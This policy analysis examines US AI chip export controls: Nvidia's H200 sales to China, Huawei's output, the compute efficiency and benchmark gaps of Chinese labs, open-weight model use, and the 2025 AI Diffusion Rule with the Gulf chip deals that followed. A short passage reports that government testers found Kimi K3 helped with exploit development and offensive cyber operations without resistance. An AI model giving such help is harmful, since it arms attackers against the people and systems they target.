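Nvidia made its $2.4 billion in sales under tight restrictions, and an open market could be worth far more. If all 2.6 million chips without approval were genuine orders at $25,000 each, they would be worth $64 billion to Nvidia and AMD together. That is a large sum even for Nvidia, whose total revenue in the half-year to July 2026 was $178 billion. But it would have been extra revenue only if the two companies had made 2.6 million extra chips.

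### Whether a refused chip goes to an American buyer

Nvidia cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that by October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Most of the increase came from multi-year memory contracts.

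BIS issued its rule on foreign data centres with Chinese customers the day before Nvidia's November results. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said that it would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders, and in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* she expects strong results "with demand far exceeding supply". Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75% at the same time. Her statement carries some weight because a chipmaker that wants looser controls has a strong incentive to say that they hurt its business.

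This kind of reallocation failed with the H20. Nvidia had already made those chips, to a weak specification that only Chinese buyers had a reason to accept, so a sudden ban left it with billions of dollars of unwanted stock. If Nvidia has not yet built an H200, it can use the parts and factory time for something else.

How much computing power other buyers gain depends on which input is scarce. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, has 192. If memory is scarce, the supply for 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 73,000 B200s. Each B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so those 73,000 chips match about 167,000 H200s. If processor silicon is scarce, the gain is smaller. A B200 contains two large pieces of silicon and an H200 contains one, so the silicon for 100,000 H200s would make 50,000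 B200s, which match about 114,000 H200s. In both cases the rest of the world gains more computing power than China loses, because the factories are making a better chip.

This calculation assumes that factories can switch freely, which becomes less true as Nvidia introduces new products. Its newest generation, Vera Rubin, uses a more advanced manufacturing process and a newer type of memory, so H200 production lines cannot simply switch to it. Chips already in a warehouse do not free any capacity, although somebody else may buy them. Supply also grows over several years. Kress said Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion, and Chinese sales could in principle help finance that. But Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to be limiting expansion.

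Congress nearly required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate attached this requirement, the GAIN AI Act, to its version of the 2026 defence bill. Microsoft, a very large buyer of chips, supported it. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final law, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.

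Nvidia objected that it already looked after American customers, so the bill would restrict competition abroad to solve a nonexistent problem. A formal right of first refusal could also slow every sale while sellers waited for domestic customers to decide, and it would give companies like Microsoft some control over what their foreign competitors could buy. But Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan* that American and allied companies should not have to compete with Chinese ones for the best chips.

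The certification in the January 2026 rule is a weaker version of the GAIN AI Act. The Act would have let buyers object, whereas the rule relies on the seller's word and on whatever BIS does to check it. It is hard to see how a seller can promise not to divert manufacturing capacity while telling investors that demand far exceeds supply. The promise is easier to keep for the H200 itself, which is two generations old and no longer wanted by many American buyers.

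Even when the chips go elsewhere, the buyers who gain may not be the ones Congress has in mind. The hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Foreign customers are also waiting to buy. Refusing a Chinese order frees some capacity for American AI work, but most of it probably goes to the companies that already have the most chips.

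### What Huawei has gained

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was arguing for looser rules, and his figure would not include smuggled chips. Smuggling is not trivial, since the Justice Department broke up a network in December 2025 that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. More importantly, Nvidia's share can collapse even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. If Chinese companies would have bought a million Nvidia chips and cannot, most of those chips may go unreplaced.

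Estimates of Huawei's output suggest that it is far below Chinese demand for American chips. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, would produce 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025. That forecast is probably too low, because it assumed no growth from 2024. Still, BIS approved more than four times that number of American chips in six months, and Chinese companies had applied for about seventeen times that number.

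Huawei's chips are also weaker. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD (2026) quoted him in testimony to Congress in January. He and FDD both want strict controls. Comparing single chips overstates Nvidia's advantage, because Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking more chips together. McGuire thinks this strategy is failing too.

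In December 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote a letter responding to reports that the White House had allowed H200 sales partly because Huawei was catching up. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he attributed Huawei's gains to a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories alone, to be worse. If he is right, those gains came from a failure to enforce the controls and are weak evidence that the controls pushed Huawei to innovate.

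The controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor, which left Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives. But the October 2022 rules also restricted the machines China needs to make advanced chips, which limits how many Huawei can sell. Beijing let Alibaba and DeepSeek buy H200s, apparently because domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. If Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, banning Nvidia's chips would have added little to its sales in the short run, although Huawei could charge more and count on its customers staying.

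Beijing also had its own reasons to favour Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aimed at technological self-reliance, and that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. Consistent with this, Beijing held back American chips in 2026 that Washington was willing to sell. Nvidia would therefore probably have lost part of its Chinese market even without American controls, though later and more slowly.

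The controls may still have made a difference. After the H20 ban, a Chinese company that planned its data centres around Nvidia had to consider that Washington might cut off supply again at any time, much as European satellite makers did with American components. Beijing could point to the same risk when it told companies to buy Chinese. Chinese companies had resisted that policy because Nvidia's products were better, but the controls may have given them a reason to follow it.

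The most lasting effect could be on software. Chinese developers have preferred Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, its programming platform, which Tom's Hardware describes as far better than any Chinese equivalent. Huang and others who wanted to sell more chips to China argued that sales would keep its developers dependent on American technology. FDD calls this a myth, arguing that Beijing will pursue independence however many chips it can buy. Both sides could be partly right, since engineers can keep using the tools they know while their government insists on independence. But once a company has paid to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips, it has much less reason to return to Nvidia. Current revenue figures don't measure that loss, because it would reduce Nvidia's sales only if both governments reopened the market and those customers stayed away.

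## Chinese AI laboratories under chip limits

If chip controls work as intended, they should most hinder the laboratories that train China's most advanced models. These laboratories do have less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Yet Chinese models have mostly stayed within months of the best American ones. Either the controls have hindered Chinese laboratories little, or those laboratories would have done considerably better with more chips.

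### The chips behind DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek, a laboratory backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek's published cost for V3 covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries, earlier research and the experiments used to choose the design. A company that buys its chips also pays much more at the start. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips cost about $61 million. The excluded experiments matter most for judging how much compute a laboratory needs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek is similar, the published figure covers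 only a small part of the compute that V3 required.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which has the same design as V3 but was trained further to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1, the most similar OpenAI model. It also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

V4 followed in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger version, V4-Pro, that was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It uses 49 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 but less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier.

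Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand on GB300 servers, which use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The White House was arguing at the time for tighter rules on rented chips abroad. If the account is right, Moonshot had advanced American chips, and K3 is poor evidence that a laboratory can do without them.

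### How the models save computing power

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. This design, a mixture of experts, lets the model store a lot of knowledge while doing about 6% of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would need. It doesn't save memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded.

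Low-precision arithmetic saves memory as well as time. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, when 16-bit numbers had been more common. An 8-bit number takes up half the space, and an H100 can process about twice as many each second. Rounding errors can spoil a training run, so engineers keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In V4, DeepSeek cut the experts' parameters to 4 bits. For now this mainly saves memory, because current chips do the calculation no faster than with 8 bits.

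Compressed attention helps with long texts. As a model generates text, it uses a stored record of each earlier token, and in a long document these records can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a shorter summary for each token, which cuts the memory needed by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens, and some of its layers use only the most relevant ones. For a million-token text, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the stored records that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The company compressed the records again in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with the stated aim of making long tasks cheaper to run.

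### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Some commentators credit R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under the export controls. If they are right, the controls may have backfired by pushing Chinese laboratories to find cheaper methods sooner.

The best evidence that chip limits create extra engineering work is how DeepSeek handled the H800's slow connections. Its engineers wrote software that moves data between chips while the chips are still calculating, so they spend little time waiting. The engineers also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each calculation across several chips and needs very fast links between them. They would probably have put less effort into these workarounds with H100s. However, much of the data moves between servers, over links that also slow down large clusters of unrestricted chips.

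The other methods have a longer history. DeepSeek's report traces sparse experts to earlier work, including GShard, a system that Google researchers designed before the controls existed. Microsoft and the French company Mistral both released sparse-expert models in 2024, though export rules had not left either company short of chips. DeepSeek's report also cites several earlier papers on low-precision training. V3's form of compressed attention is more clearly DeepSeek's own invention, but it lowers the cost of answering questions, which any company that answers millions of them wants to do however many chips it can buy.

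As a rough test, the table compares compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures are Epoch AI's, except for V4-Pro, whose compute is the estimate above and whose score comes from *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
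| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | about 9.7 × 10^24 | 149 |

V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the compute. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. Over 21 months that comes to a sixfold saving, almost exactly the difference between the two models. V3 also scored seven points higher, so it was somewhat ahead of the trend, but most of its saving was in line with progress across the field.

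*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary formulas to a model of V3's size and design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore did not depend on a hidden trick, and DeepSeek's figure for the final run is more believable.

V4 is harder to explain by the general trend. It nearly matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, while the trend would predict half the compute. Part of the difference may be an error in the GPT-5 estimate, and the V4 figure leaves out the training that follows the main run. V4 may also have benefited from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several times over, though probably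 not tenfold, so it could account for V4's whole advantage without any contribution from chip scarcity.

Comparing models released at about the same time and with similar compute would be more informative. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 146 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141, each using just under 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That favours the Chinese model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to use its best methods in gpt-oss because it was giving the model away.

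A shortage of chips can also slow gains in efficiency, because researchers find better methods by trial and error and need compute to check that an idea still works in a large model. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage may encourage risky ideas that save compute, but notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models when they had plenty of compute. The shortage probably made Chinese laboratories work harder on communication between chips and on the cost of running models, but it seems unlikely to have caused most of their progress. Even if it had, they could have done more research by applying the same methods to more chips.

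Chinese AI laboratories say they are short of compute. According to BlueDot Impact, DeepSeek's leaders openly admit that the shortage holds them back relative to American companies. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Such statements could help a company win support from Beijing, but they also suggest to Washington that the controls are working, and a Chinese laboratory has no obvious reason to exaggerate their effect.

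### How far behind the laboratories are

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. More recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep private. The best open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so these estimates also show roughly how far behind Chinese laboratories are.

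In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the leading models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The test was lenient, since the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated comparisons. When the open model had to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K3 roughly fits these estimates. It scored 157.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed in March 2026, about four months before K3 appeared.

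These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise for public ones, and that American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testing can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

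In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing may not have lasted.

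None of these numbers measures the effect of the controls, because we don't know how large the gap would have been without them. Comparing the years before and after doesn't help much. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, points out that the controls arrived in October 2022 and ChatGPT in November. Chinese laboratories lost access to the best chips just as they discovered how far behind they were, so the effects of these two events are almost impossible to separate.

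American companies also spend much more on AI than Chinese ones. The ratio is 23 to 1 in Stanford AI Index figures discussed in The Next Web (2026), though the gap may be less dramatic than it looks, according to the article. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Without any controls, Chinese laboratories would probably still have bought fewer chips than American ones.

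DeepSeek had H800s, and other laboratories have rented or smuggled better chips, so the measured gap reflects incomplete controls. Stricter enforcement could widen the gap.

A small gap in model performance can also hide a large loss of original research. A laboratory with much less compute can stay a few months behind a rival by copying ideas and learning from the rival's outputs, but it may have to give up research that nobody else is doing, a loss that would not appear in any benchmark.

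### Huawei's chips and the supply of answers

If Chinese laboratories could train on Chinese chips, American licences would matter much less to them. So far the evidence is better for running models on Huawei's chips than for training on them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system that links 384 chips. DeepSeek tested one of V4's main techniques, which overlaps communication with calculation, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The technique ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the code, which suggests that most outside developers still use Nvidia's chips.

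Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Fedasiuk, who supports tighter controls, cites a former OpenAI researcher's finding that nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on frontier chips, even where the rules should have prevented it. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's use of H800s and Moonshot's reported use of GB300s.

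A laboratory also needs chips to serve its users, and a shortage could limit its income and the usefulness of its research. A commentator quoted by NDTV thought that serving millions of people reliably had become harder than building a capable model. This is plausible, but prices give mixed evidence of a shortage. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, so it is not selling the model as a cheap substitute. DeepSeek's prices are very low, which would be odd if it had to turn customers away.

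Efficient design explains part of this. DeepSeek's H800s each produced about 1,850 tokens a second when running V3 and R1. At $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens cost roughly 30 cents, excluding idle time and the work of reading the user's text. Releasing the weights also eases any shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, including in countries where Nvidia sells freely.

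### Users of Chinese models outside China

Because anyone can download these models, people elsewhere also lose out when a laboratory in China slows down. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that Alibaba's Qwen had become the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, by March 2026. Developers had by then published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the site. That figure measures how often developers have adapted Qwen, not how much anyone uses the results, and many of these models probably get very little use.

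Companies seem to choose these models mainly for their price. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said use of open-weight models had surged because the leading models were too expensive. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, although Epoch AI cautions that most Claude users don't access Claude through OpenRouter.

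AISI has firmer figures on the savings. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a research group that runs a model itself may pay more. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory to load, or ten H200s, even at four bits per parameter.

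If the controls delay the next Chinese model by a few months, its users elsewhere lose a few months of improvement. They keep the models they already have, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. Some would switch to American models and pay more, so part of their loss would be a gain for American developers. The loss is spread over many small users who have no say in the licensing decision, and for most of them it is probably modest. It would be much larger if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models.

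Supporters of the controls object to counting all of this use as a benefit. AISI points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it unmonitored, and that the developer can't reverse the release. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Slowing a laboratory gives defenders more time to fix such weaknesses.

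Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He competes with Chinese laboratories, but the independent estimates are close to his. Ten weeks later, Axios took K3's strong results as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In the government tests, however, K3 was still well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, so its general scores were a poor guide to this danger.

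The same release can help a company cut its costs and help a criminal attack that company. The benefit is easier to measure because it shows up in prices, while the harm depends on attacks that may never happen. Delaying such a release is mostly a loss for ordinary uses such as translation or routine programming, but where cyber capabilities are concerned, a delay of several months may well do more good than harm.

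The controls could also harm research by discouraging Chinese and American scientists from working together, but there is little evidence that they have reduced joint papers. Chip licences don't forbid co-authorship, and DeepSeek still publishes its methods in detail. Migration figures are at best indirect evidence. The Next Web, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with four-fifths of that fall in the latest year. But the figure covers scholars from every country, and those who stay in China can still write papers with American colleagues. The timing of the drop also fits changes in immigration policy better than chip controls, which began in 2022.

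## The 2025 plan for a worldwide chip licence and the country deals that followed

Export controls aimed at China are hard to enforce because a Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to fix this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips sold anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave companies until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13 and began negotiating with individual countries instead.

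### How the rule would have worked

Under the plan, exporters would have needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. How easily they could get a licence, or avoid needing one, would have depended on where the buyer had its headquarters.

Companies from the United States and eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, France and Germany, could go on buying without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders and promised not to rent outsiders enough compute to train a leading model. China and the other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under a near-total ban. Every other country fell into a middle group. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean lists Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates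 (UAE) among its members.

Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its quota and refuse them after that. A government could double its quota by giving Washington security assurances. Small orders exempt from licensing did not count towards the quota.

A company could avoid the national quota by becoming an approved operator, which the rule called a validated end user. An approved company from the middle group received its own quota in each country where it built data centres. BIS set these quotas so that the company's largest cluster would be about twelve months behind what the most advanced models required. The national quota of 50,000 chips, which dominated the public debate, applied only to companies without this status, and several approved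 operators could build in the same country.

The table converts the quotas into numbers of chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| Country quota with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,000 |
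| Approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 11,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,000 |

The country quota stayed the same over the three years, so it would have covered fewer chips as chips improved. The operator quotas were cumulative and grew eightfold.

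Companies from the partner countries could apply for a broader status that let them build almost anywhere, but they could place at most 25% of their computing power outside the partner countries and at most 7% in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

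The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the security conditions that approved operators had to meet. These included checks on owners, suppliers and staff, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data. A company with the broader status also had to notify the bureau 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre.

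### The case for licensing everyone

BIS argued that it could prevent the worst risks by controlling where companies build the largest clusters, while leaving most other trade alone. It accepted that people would miss some of AI's benefits unless trustworthy foreign companies could buy chips in large numbers. It intended the quotas for the middle group of countries to be large enough for all but the most advanced models. People in those countries could also keep using American models over the internet, which the rule did not restrict.

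The rule was also meant to make American policy more predictable. The about forty countries already on the licence list, including the Gulf states, had no published figure for how many chips they could expect, so a three-year quota with a presumption of approval could have been an improvement for them. Poland and Switzerland had needed no licence for their own companies' purchases, so the quota only added a restriction for them.

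Supporters also saw a chance to raise security standards abroad while foreign buyers had few alternatives to Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the world's AI market. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", according to its *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A common standard helps because a data-centre company that pays for strict security loses business to competitors that don't, unless they all need the same status to get chips.

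According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), several prominent American technology firms criticised the rule while other AI companies supported it. Anthropic, one of the supporters, had little to lose because it sells access to its models over the internet and gets its computing power from American companies that would probably have qualified for the broader status.

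BIS did little to estimate what the rule would cost. It expected 800 more paperwork submissions and listed no form as taking longer than an hour and a half, so the total is at most 1,200 hours. That total excludes lost sales, delayed data centres and the expense of meeting the security conditions. BIS also did not analyse the effect on small businesses, and it did not have to, because the law exempts export controls from the usual consultation before a rule is issued.

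### Objections from companies and allies

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it came out. Oracle, which sells cloud computing and was planning a large investment in Malaysia, warned that American companies would lose 80% of the world chip market to China. That figure is hard to believe, because most of the world's AI data centres are in the United States and the partner countries, where companies could have bought as many chips as before.

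*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that this understates the harm to countries whose industries were growing quickly. Malaysia, for example, was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. The analysis also predicts that countries in the middle group would turn to open-source AI, to which China contributes the most, and so help to build the rival technology that Washington wanted to prevent.

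Part of that prediction came true even though no country was ever subject to a quota, as Alibaba's Qwen models became popular with developers. Quotas might have strengthened the trend, but running a downloaded model also takes chips, so a country that switched to a Chinese model would still have faced the limit. Switching would have helped mainly if the Chinese model needed less computing power.

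The main complaint in Europe was that the plan divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were among the partners. A German company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Germany, while a Polish company building one in Poland would have needed a licence or approved status. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat. Poland's digital affairs minister also protested, and Swiss officials raised the matter with the US government.

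It isn't clear that the quotas would have held these countries back much in the short term. Alps, Switzerland's national research supercomputer, has about 10,750 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. A second machine of the same size would have used about a fifth of the Swiss quota. Scientific computing could have grown a good deal under such a limit, but a single large commercial data centre could have used it all.

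India had a stronger complaint about quantity, since it would have received the same basic quota as Luxembourg despite having 1.4 billion people to Luxembourg's fewer than 700,000. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, notes that some imports would not have counted towards the quotas, so India's real limit was higher. How much higher would have depended on how quickly BIS approved operators, which was never tested.

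For close allies, their ranking may have mattered as much as the number of chips they could buy. Poland hosts American troops and buys American weapons, yet the rule put it in a lower group than neighbouring Germany, which the Polish government could resent even if it was never refused chips.

### Why BIS dropped it

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm O'Melveny (2025), the agency cited industry concerns that the rule was suppressing innovation, limiting access to world markets and hampering diplomacy with the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", as reported in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

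Allied governments had complained publicly, which was some evidence of damage to diplomacy, but the damage to innovation was only a forecast. No exporter had lost a sale to a quota, and no laboratory had waited for a licence under the new system. Some companies may have postponed data centres between January and May because they expected the rule to take effect, but the same expectation gave others a reason to order chips early. The two effects can't be separated using Nvidia's sales in those months. BIS had predicted four months earlier that trade would continue "largely unimpeded", so it had reversed its forecast without new data. The rule's benefits are just as hard to judge, because it never had a chance to stop any smuggling.

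The timing suggests another motive. President Trump was travelling to the Middle East that week, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the media had predicted the decision would coincide with his trip. American executives were there looking for AI deals, and a fixed quota for every country would have left the president much less to offer.

The announcement ended the quotas in practice, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In January 2025 BIS had moved part of the 2023 licence rule for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the same section as the new worldwide licence. When BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, companies had to work out which parts of that section still applied.

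Some companies apparently misunderstood the policy. According to the National Law Review (2026), it caused confusion across the industry and left companies at risk of breaking the law by accident. BIS did not state clearly until May 31, 2026, that the older requirement had never lapsed. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips "until further notice". Mondaq (2026) says this left them with some uncertainty because the agency gave no timetable.

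Unlike the quotas, this uncertainty affected companies, but there is no estimate of its cost. It may have increased sales for a time, if some exporters wrongly believed they could supply Chinese subsidiaries. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, when it issued new controls on data centres with Chinese customers. BIS confirmed in the new text that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

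### Deals with the Gulf states

After the United States dropped the rule, Poland, Switzerland and India could buy chips for their own companies without a licence, as before. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed one because a 2023 rule covered them. Both countries had money, cheap energy and ambitious plans for data centres, so they and the United States had reasons to negotiate.

There was already a model for such a deal. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Biden administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. This is fairly good evidence that a licence can win security concessions, since G42 needed American permission to get the chips it wanted.

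In May 2025, during Trump's visit, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. If all 500,000 were GB300s, one year's imports would total 30 billion TPP, or 38 times a country's basic three-year quota under the dropped rule.

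The licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said it received one for the UAE in September, for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. By TPP, that is roughly 19,000 H100s. G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to wait until November 2025, six months after the announcements, when the Commerce Department allowed both to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements.

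Those 35,000 chips amount to 2.1 billion TPP. Under the dropped rule, an approved operator could have had up to 1.6 billion TPP in one country at the end of 2025 and 1.9 billion in early 2026. If BIS had approved G42 as an operator, the company would have been entitled to almost as much computing power without the presidential visit and negotiations. The negotiations added the prospect of far more later, subject to further licences.

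Gulf buyers' licences also reportedly required them to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* concludes that this effectively doubled the price of the hardware.

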